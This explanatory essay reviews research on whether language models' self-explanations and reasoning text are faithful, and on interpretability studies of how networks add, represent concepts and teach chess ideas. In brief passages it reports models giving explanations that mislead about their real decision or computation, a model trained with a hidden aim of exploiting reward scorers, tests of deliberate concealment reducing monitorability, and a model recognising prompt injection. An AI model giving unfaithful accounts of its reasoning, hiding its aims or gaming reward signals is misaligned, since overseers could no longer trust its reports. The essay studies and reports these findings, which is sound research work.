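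The volunteers' notes on their predictions suggest that an explanation helped when GPT-4 had named a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, GPT-4 mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch at school. An explanation didn't help when the new question changed a condition that GPT-4 hadn't mentioned. Some volunteers switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the new answer.

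### What model judges learn from explanations

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from experiments without people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested self-explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 36.5% of the largest possible gain.

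Much of that gain may have little to do with the model that wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements provided 88% to 95% of the gain, depending on the model family. That share of the gain seems to come from general information about why someone might give that answer. The small remainder was consistent across all five families, and they attribute it to models having some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

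The explanations were also sometimes misleading. For the larger models, in roughly 6% to 9% of cases, all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although a reader who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again.

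Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers should therefore not judge faithfulness from a single run. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for two models by asking them the same questions many times. A predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved 77.8% of the largest possible gain for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9% of that maximum. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma.

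The form of an explanation makes a big difference too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-written explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of an input that influenced the output most. To find these parts, a program changes pieces of the input and records how the output changes. Three fairly small models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. No people took part in this experiment. The gains below show how much more often its prediction exactly matched the model's answer:

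| Explanation | Gain in points, across three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential features, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

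A fixed template that quoted the influential sentence did much better than a version that another model had rewritten to read well, so fluent writing wasn't what helped.

Reasoning text did best, but again most of the gain wasn't specific to the model. With Llama's reasoning text, GPT-5-mini was 24.0 points more accurate at predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 points more accurate at predicting the other two models. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage, such as whether it answers the question. In one example, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning text already stated that the passage didn't mention such an office. A person could learn this by reading the passage carefully, without a model's reasoning.

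### Judges that bypass the explanation

A judge predicting a system's answers may hardly need an explanation if it can solve the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using language models as judges to predict how a network would classify texts, for example by the profession of the person described. Some judges saw examples of the network's outputs with explanations, and others saw only the names of the categories.

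Judges that saw only the names scored above 70% on several collections of texts. The researchers had chosen texts so that the network was wrong on half of them, so a judge that always gave the right category would score 50%. To reach 70%, it must also match at least 40% of the network's errors:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The judges managed this without any information about the network, presumably because they and the network found some of the same texts confusing. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions, and explanations of very different quality could lead to the same score. For the category "dentist", one method produced relevant words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another produced "Scholarship" and "Professor". Judges scored 71.2% with either method on the set of professions that included dentists.

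Hiding the category names, so that the judge has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1", is an obvious remedy, but it lets an explanation score well by revealing which name belongs to which number. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with an explanation designed only to name the predicted category. If the network put a text in Class 0, the explanation was "surgeon", so a judge could work out that Class 0 meant surgeons and classify new texts by itself. This explanation beat all the other methods of the same type, although it contained no information about how the network recognises a surgeon.

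The gains were small but mostly significant, and they were clearest when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. One of the four judges also showed a different pattern from the rest. These results therefore don't prove that judges ignore explanations, but they are a good reason not to treat a gain for a model judge as a gain for people. A model judge can score well without learning anything about the system, and when it does use the explanation, it may use it differently from people.

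### Which sentence led to which?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell how each step in a model's reasoning text led to the next. They used texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school mathematics problems. For a chosen sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the chosen sentence again. If its meaning changed, the chosen sentence depended on the deleted one.

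Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions about these texts. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the one earlier sentence whose deletion would change the target. They also saw how the changed target would begin. They earned a bonus for doing well and typically spent about 44 seconds on a question.

Participants got 29% right, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did frequent users of AI. Accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% for Qwen3's, so people's ideas about how Qwen3's text worked led them to do worse than guessing.

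Agreement among participants didn't reliably indicate a correct answer either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer. The paper's summary gives the accuracy of these majority answers as 42%, but the main text gives 40%. Only 40% is possible, since ten right answers out of 25 make 40% and eleven make 44%. Random guesses would get at least ten out of 25 right about 7% of the time, so even the majority answers may have been no more accurate than chance.

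One of the questions shows what makes the test so hard. James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the model has to calculate the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates are:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, which includes the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
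- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B is the natural choice because the target repeats a fact stated in B. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find" instead of stating the length of a sprint.

But this doesn't show that the model calculated the distance differently. It may well have reached the right total, 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres, with or without C. Levy and colleagues compared only the next sentence, which could differ because the reasoning changed or because only the order or style of the writing did. Their test also doesn't show that the 60 metres in B were irrelevant, because the model could still read that number in the problem after the researchers deleted B.

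Another question has the same problem. A model had worked out that 16 glasses cost $64, and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this sentence depended on an earlier discount calculation, but it actually depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight to stating the total cost. The deletion changed whether the model stopped to check its work, but the model had already finished the calculation by then.

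The method can also exaggerate small effects because the models always chose the most probable next token. If "Each" has a probability of 0.31 and "So" has 0.30, deleting almost any earlier sentence might reverse their order and so change the whole sentence. Levy and colleagues left out borderline changes in meaning, but that wouldn't exclude a large change in meaning caused by a tiny change in probability.

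Both models also solved all 15 problems, and may not have needed most of the text to do so. On problems too hard to solve without writing out intermediate results, later steps have to use earlier ones, and readers might find the links between steps more easily. Levy and colleagues expect the same mismatch in other kinds of task, but they haven't tested this.

So the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. People can't tell from a simple reasoning text which earlier sentence made the model write the next one. They may still understand the calculation and predict the final answer. Readers who conclude from such a text that a particular remark led the model to its decision are making the kind of judgement that participants got wrong about seven times in ten.

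### Is reasoning text faithful?

Researchers also test faithfulness without human readers. In one common method, they plant a cue in a question, such as a hint that favours a certain answer, and check whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. Mayne and colleagues object that newer models rarely fall for such cues, which leaves little to measure. In another test, a model names the words that decided its answer, and the researchers remove those words and ask again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind and found that the result depended heavily on the model and the task. A user therefore can't assume that a model that explains itself faithfully on one task will do so on another.

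Asking a model for an explanation may change what it does. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that such a request can make a model less accurate. The model may then be explaining an answer it would not have given without the request.

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues. In their main experiment, models' explanations helped to predict the models' behaviour, but the benefit varied widely by subject, from 6.0% of the largest possible gain on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. They reached the same overall conclusion when they replaced the explanations with the models' reasoning text, so reasoning text also contains information that helps to predict a model, at least when another model reads it.

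None of the models in that experiment had an obvious incentive to hide its reasons. Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown how faithfulness in these ordinary conditions relates to faithfulness when a model may be trying to conceal its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra in tests of deliberate concealment.

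## What does looking inside networks show about how they reason?

A model's explanation of its answer may not match how it computed that answer, so researchers also study the computation directly. They have identified nearly all of the procedure that each of a few small networks uses, and parts of the procedures that large networks use. Hardly anyone would have guessed some of these procedures, but others look familiar.

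### Kinds of opacity

Looking inside a system removes only some of the reasons it is opaque. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at UC Berkeley, described three reasons in 2016. A company or government may keep the system secret. The person examining it may not have the training to read code. Or the system may be so large, and work in such an unfamiliar way, that even an expert with full access can't follow it.

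The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity in 2009 as a relation between a process and a person. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter, and essentially opaque if no human mind could know them all. Large computer simulations are often essentially opaque because they run through more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime.

Kathleen Creel, another philosopher, asked in 2020 what a person could know about such a system, and separated three kinds of transparency:

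- functional: knowing the algorithm that the system as a whole follows
- structural: knowing how the code carries out that algorithm
- run: knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion

A language model can be transparent in one of these ways and opaque in another. Anyone can download Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, along with code to run it. A programmer can read how that code multiplies and adds, and a researcher can record every number the model calculates while it answers a question, which is close to full run transparency. But nobody can state the procedure by which the model answers a legal question, for example, so it has little functional transparency. Reading the parameters wouldn't help much, and getting through all 27 billion at one per second, without stopping, would take about 850 years.

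### Are people any less opaque?

People are opaque too. No one, including the judge, can list the steps by which a judge's brain reaches a decision. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, point out that judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain their decisions, yet this seems to worry people less than unexplained decisions by algorithms. They suggest that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

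Three online experiments with about 400 participants each tested this. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a human expert or an algorithm makes decisions. Half first had to explain the process in detail.

| Decision-maker | Average rating | Average rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
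| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain how decisions were made lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding much more for human experts than for algorithms. Participants apparently thought they knew how a judge assesses risk until they had to describe it.

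Part of this illusion seems to come from projection, in which people imagine how they would decide and take that for knowledge of how someone else decides. In a further experiment, Bonezzi and colleagues told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a defendant's risk, and told others that it is very difficult. Trying to explain a judge's method lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding by 1.38 points if they had been told the task was easy, but by only 0.48 if they had been told it was difficult. What they were told made no clear difference to their ratings for an algorithm. When participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, the illusion of understanding the radiologist also shrank, from 1.06 points to 0.36.

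These experiments measured how well people felt they understood a decision, but didn't test whether they could predict one. Someone may be unable to describe how a friend chooses a restaurant and still guess the choice correctly. Participants in the experiments by He and colleagues predicted other people much better than they predicted GPT-4o, probably because people have minds of the same kind. This argument is weaker for experts' decisions, such as a doctor's reading of a scan, because most people have never read one. Still, a judge and an algorithm can be equally hard to explain without being equally hard to predict.

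### Addition on a circle

The best-understood procedure researchers have found in a network is a strange way to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. Clocks work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

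This network has fewer than 230,000 parameters. A patient person could read them all in three days and still have no idea how the network adds. It is therefore hard to understand mostly because of its form rather than its size, since nothing in the list of numbers is labelled as a step.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle with 113 equally spaced positions. The number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many positions the network moves for each step of one. The network then calculates the angle of the sum from the sines and cosines of the two separate angles:

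cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score by turning back through the angle of c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of full turns. Because 113 is prime, the correct answer is the only one from 0 to 112 that gives such an angle. For 60 + 70 and c = 17, the difference a + b − c is 113, so the angle is k full turns.

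A single circle would be a risky way to choose, since some wrong answer would always be just one position away and score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. If all five counted equally, the scores for 60 + 70 would be:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 5.0 |
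| 1 and 33 (the best wrong answers) | 2.6 |
| 16 and 18 | −2.0 |

A person who makes a slip in adding might well say 18. For this network, 18 is a much worse candidate than 33.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The formula with five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the measure of error fell by about four fifths, so the formula seems to leave out mostly noise. Removing the five frequencies from the computation reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

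The same analysis explained why the network improved suddenly on pairs it had not been trained on. Nanda and colleagues trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 rounds of training, when it learned to solve nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". The circular method had been developing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, but most of this progress did not show in the test scores. The scores jumped when training removed the memorised answers.

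Few people would guess this method. Mathematicians have known the identities for centuries, but most people would expect the network to add 60 and 70 and then subtract 113. Once explained, though, the method isn't hard to follow. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as representing numbers as rotations and combining them, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls it "completely understandable".

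Other networks have learned similar methods, but not all have. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image generator that does modular addition with pictures. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work showing that networks without attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, can learn a method that doesn't use these identities. So even on a task this simple, two networks that give the same answers may reach them in different ways.

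### How language models add

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other uses something like a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimated range is 88 to 97, for example, the answer is 95, because it is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

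When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but it doesn't match what they found inside the network. This is probably because Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to do addition separately, by getting better at predicting the answers.

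A person could have guessed part of this method, because people also estimate a total or check its last digit. They would be less likely to guess that the model does both at once and never carries, especially after reading the model's own explanation. But anyone can follow the method once they know it.

Knowing the method also gives some idea of how it could fail. If the rough estimate were too low, the answer would probably be wrong by exactly ten, giving 85. A pupil who forgets to carry the one also gets 85. The same mistake can come from two different methods, so a teacher who treated the model like the pupil would correct a step the model never takes.

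Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of addition in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add by turning these helices, much as the small network turns its circles. The two accounts may be compatible, because a number's height on the helix could represent its rough size and its position around the helix could represent its last digit. But the teams studied different models, which may add in different ways.

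*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) shows how such research can help predict errors. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to choose the first digit before it has written the later ones, so it must work out in advance whether a one will carry over. The models in this study looked only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the first digits add up to 3 and the middle digits to 9, so the answer starts with 4 only if the last digits produce a carry. They do, and the answer is 402. A model that looks only as far as the middle digits can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

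The study found that models failed on exactly those sums where looking one digit ahead wasn't enough. Most adults would hardly notice a difference between such a sum and one with a single carry, so they wouldn't expect the model to fail by judging how hard the sum feels to them. A user who knows about the limit can predict which sums the model is likely to get wrong, or let it use a calculator.

### Human concepts in a chess program

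Networks also develop some concepts that people already have. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so it couldn't have learned any human concepts by copying people.

The researchers looked for these concepts with probes, which are simple formulas for calculating something, such as how safe a king is, from the numbers inside the network. If a probe is accurate, the network contains that information in an accessible form. The researchers also tried to calculate each concept directly from the network's input. Many concepts were easier to calculate from the internal numbers than from the input, so the network had already partly calculated them.

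The program also learned chess concepts in roughly the order that many players do. Early in training, its evaluation of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and the number of available moves became important later. However, McGrath and colleagues found that the program didn't simply repeat the history of human chess. A second training run developed the concepts in a very similar way. This suggests that some of our chess concepts reflect the game itself as well as the people who invented them.

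However, probes can only find what researchers look for. McGrath and colleagues took most of their concepts from chess programs that people had written. Their probes showed that AlphaZero represents these concepts, though usually incompletely, but could not show how much else it had learned. Later researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were new even to grandmasters. As McGrath and colleagues say, a probe also shows only a correlation, so a network might contain information about the king's safety without using it to choose a move.

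### Unspoken words in a language model

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing what happens. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this on a large scale in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for words that a model is ready to output, even if it never does.

At each token, a language model carries a long list of numbers, which each of its layers updates in turn. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to these numbers at one layer affects the numbers at the last layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. They could then calculate a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

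scores ≈ W × J × h

Here h is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, J is the average effect of small changes in h on the last layer, and W turns the last layer's numbers into token scores. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for J. The highest-scoring tokens are roughly those the model is most ready to output, now or later.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. A person would also identify the animal first and then recall how many legs it has, so people can easily guess this procedure.

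Such replacements don't always work. On 50 questions with one hidden step, they changed the answer as expected in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and for the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another experiment, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another and asked several questions about each. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Replacing numbers was the least reliable, perhaps because the model does some of its arithmetic outside the part that the lens can read, or represents small numbers in a way that doesn't match the words for them.

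Even so, the lens can be used to follow a calculation. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. A person would write down the same results. But the lens doesn't show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17, and the model could have used something like the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found. A model can therefore reach the same results as a person at each step but calculate them differently.

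### What the model does without these words

The model doesn't use these words for everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

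They then removed the ten strongest words at every token across many layers. The model could still judge whether a text was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but its score on questions with a hidden step fell to almost zero. With the words removed, it did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, probably because the written steps replaced what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. So even if reasoning text is an unreliable record of why a model gave an answer, it can help the model produce that answer.

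Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division with the one between what people do without noticing, such as controlling their breathing, and what they plan deliberately. The two divisions match in some cases but not in others. A person would have to count characters to continue a text with lines of equal length, but the model keeps track of the number per line automatically, without any number words appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, number words did appear, and changing them changed the answer, so the model was counting deliberately in that task.

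The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which information becomes conscious when many specialised systems can use it at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, commented on the results at Anthropic's invitation. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes many parallels between the model and the brain, but also large differences. The brain keeps a thought active through feedback loops, which are largely absent from the model. The model can also hold about 25 of these words at a time, though they seem to amount to only about six separate ideas. Most estimates of human working memory are three or four items.

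Dehaene and Naccache also compare Claude's false account of how it adds with the reasons people invent for their own actions. In experiments on "choice blindness", for example, researchers secretly give participants the option they rejected, and many participants then explain why they chose it. People and language models therefore both give unreliable explanations of their own behavior.

The method may make the model look more human than it is, because the lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, and people already have words for those. The patterns it finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. They could still affect much more than 10% of its behaviour, but most of what the model does internally happens outside these patterns, including much of what it needs to write grammatical text. Gurnee and colleagues also say that they can't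 make sense of some of the lists of words the lens produces, and that they can't predict which tasks depend on these patterns.

### Can people use these findings?

In 2023, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested whether people could use example pictures to predict what activates individual units in image networks. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated one unit and others that barely activated it, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks.

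By this measure, none of the newer and larger networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, and some of the latest were harder. So networks that are better at recognising objects don't necessarily have features that people find clearer.

This test was also fairly easy, because very rough knowledge can be enough to choose correctly between two options, as with the guesses about adversarial images. A person who does well may still be unable to predict how the unit will respond to most pictures, let alone what the whole network will answer. But the test may also underestimate what people could understand, because networks often spread one concept over many units.

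In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, partly with interpretability tools. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. But the other three teams could also search the model's training data, so their success doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Four teams are also too few to establish a success rate.

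In a similar case, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model trained to satisfy the biases of such scoring systems, and the resulting words included "reward" and "bias". But they already knew what the model had learned, which makes it much easier to recognise the important words in a long list.

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, assesses the lens in his part of the *External commentary*. He repeated its main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, so they don't depend on Claude alone. One case especially impressed him. When Claude read fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", apparently because the model had recognised the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading. He therefore expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations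 but less useful for confirming them, and he wants more data on how often it misleads people.

### Can anyone reverse-engineer a whole model?

The modular addition result raised hopes that researchers might one day explain an entire language model in the same way. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended this aim in December 2025, arguing that researchers who understand why a model behaves as it does can fix problems more reliably than those who only see its outputs. He also argued that researchers are finding simpler and better-tested explanations. As an example, he cites small language models that he and his colleagues trained with most of their parameters fixed at zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. But such models need far more computing power to train, and nobody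 has built a leading model this way.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott of the Center for AI Safety argued against full reverse engineering of neural networks in May 2025. They compare large networks to other complex systems, such as the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions. They argue that any explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave out too much. They recommend studying larger patterns in a model's behaviour and internal activity instead.

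Nanda has also become more cautious. In December 2025 his team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to methods that help with particular problems. In his July 2026 commentary, he distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm that connects them. The J-lens finds variables, such as "spider" or 21. He doesn't expect it to reliably detect everything important in a model, and adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar".

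Lindsey and colleagues said in 2025 that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only part of the computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. This figure can't be compared directly with the 95% for modular addition, which measures how well a formula matches one network's output scores. Neither figure measures how much of a model's ordinary behaviour researchers can explain.

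The case of modular addition is also less encouraging than it looks, because addition follows a short rule and much of what a language model has learned does not. No formula connects France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, so a complete description of a model that stores a million such facts would have to list them all. No one could keep that whole description in mind, but people might still be able to consult it, as engineers consult the plans of a large aircraft that none of them knows completely.

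How complete an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. A person can predict that a model will get 147 + 255 wrong just by knowing that it looks one digit ahead. Researchers who want to be sure that a model has no hidden aim would have to check every part of it that could contain one, including parts their methods can't yet read. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set 2027 as the target for interpretability that reliably detects most problems in a model. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have reached that point. They warn that enough training could make harmful behaviour automatic, and that it might then never appear among the words their lens can find.

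## Can people learn to model machines better?

People can learn to predict a network better without a complete explanation of it, and researchers have tried several ways to help them. One team taught experts some of a machine's concepts, another gave machine concepts new names, and a third replaced people's sense of difficulty with measurements. Users can also practise, or change how they think about the machine.

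### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, for concepts that people lacked, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. McGrath and colleagues had already found human concepts in the same program.

AlphaZero has a network that assesses positions and suggests moves, and a search program that follows these suggestions several moves ahead. Schut and colleagues assumed that when AlphaZero clearly prefers one line of play to another, some idea explains the preference. They searched for it as follows:

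1. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Ideas that matter in such positions are probably ones the program learned late.
2. For each position, they took the line that AlphaZero preferred and several that it had considered and rejected.
3. They put the positions from each line into the network and recorded the numbers at one of its layers.
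4. They calculated a list of weights, v, that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones after every move t:

v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t)

Here z is the list of recorded numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The method favours lists in which most weights are zero, so that v contains little irrelevant information. If the idea is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

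Each such list counts as one concept. The concept has no name, but a computer can find positions where it applies, and these serve as examples.

Schut and colleagues tested whether each of these concepts could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples, tested it on the others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

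They then tested whether the remaining concepts were new, using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between top human players. They broke down the network's numbers for each set into basic patterns, and tried to rebuild each concept from them:

novelty = error with the human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns

A concept passed the novelty filter only if this was positive no matter how many patterns they used. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of those, leaving 17 or 18. But this filter only compares how AlphaZero's network represents two sets of games, so it could pass an idea that human players know well but seldom get to use.

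The four grandmasters included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each, and chose a move in every puzzle. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
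|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four players improved, although the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of all four improving would have been 1 in 16.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the small sample. All four players saw AlphaZero's solutions, and the final puzzles, which differed from the first ones, may have been easier. The players may also have learned to distrust the obvious move in these puzzles without learning any particular concept. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they dealt with this problem by also training it on random positions. They could have done something similar with people by showing solutions for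 unrelated concepts to some grandmasters before the final test.

### Do better moves show understanding?

In one puzzle, the natural move is to bring White's bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a wasted move. In one line, White can then profitably give up the queen.

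The grandmaster who tried this puzzle moved the bishop straight to e3, but could explain what the detour achieved after seeing AlphaZero's line. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The explanation is arguably better evidence of understanding than the score, because a player could start to favor odd bishop moves without knowing when they work.

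But a good explanation didn't always lead to a good prediction. Another concept involved prioritizing space on the board over winning back lost pieces. One player found AlphaZero's first move and explained clearly why White was in no hurry to regain a pawn. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it.

A move counted as correct only if AlphaZero had chosen it, so the scores measure how often the players agreed with the program. That is close to measuring how well they could predict it, which is the purpose of a mental model, but the players were looking for the best move rather than trying to predict AlphaZero's. They often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so they might have predicted it better than their scores suggest.

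Knowing simple facts about AlphaZero's training may also help people predict some of its choices, even if they haven't learned any of the extracted concepts. AlphaZero got no extra reward for winning quickly, so it sometimes chooses a slow win where a person would simplify the game to reduce the risk. It also learned by playing against itself, so it chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. A person in a drawn position may instead complicate the game in the hope of a mistake.

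In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. As judged by a strong Go program, these moves improved after programs surpassed the best human players in 2016, and players also tried more new moves. This suggests that experts can learn from machines on a large scale. However, they may have memorised sequences that programs recommend, and playing more like a program doesn't mean knowing where it will fail. The amateurs who beat a strong Go program by surrounding a ring of its stones had learned its weakness without learning to play like it.

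### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught their concepts through puzzles because the concepts had no names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for such concepts. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, so even a familiar word that seems to fit a machine's concept may not match it exactly.

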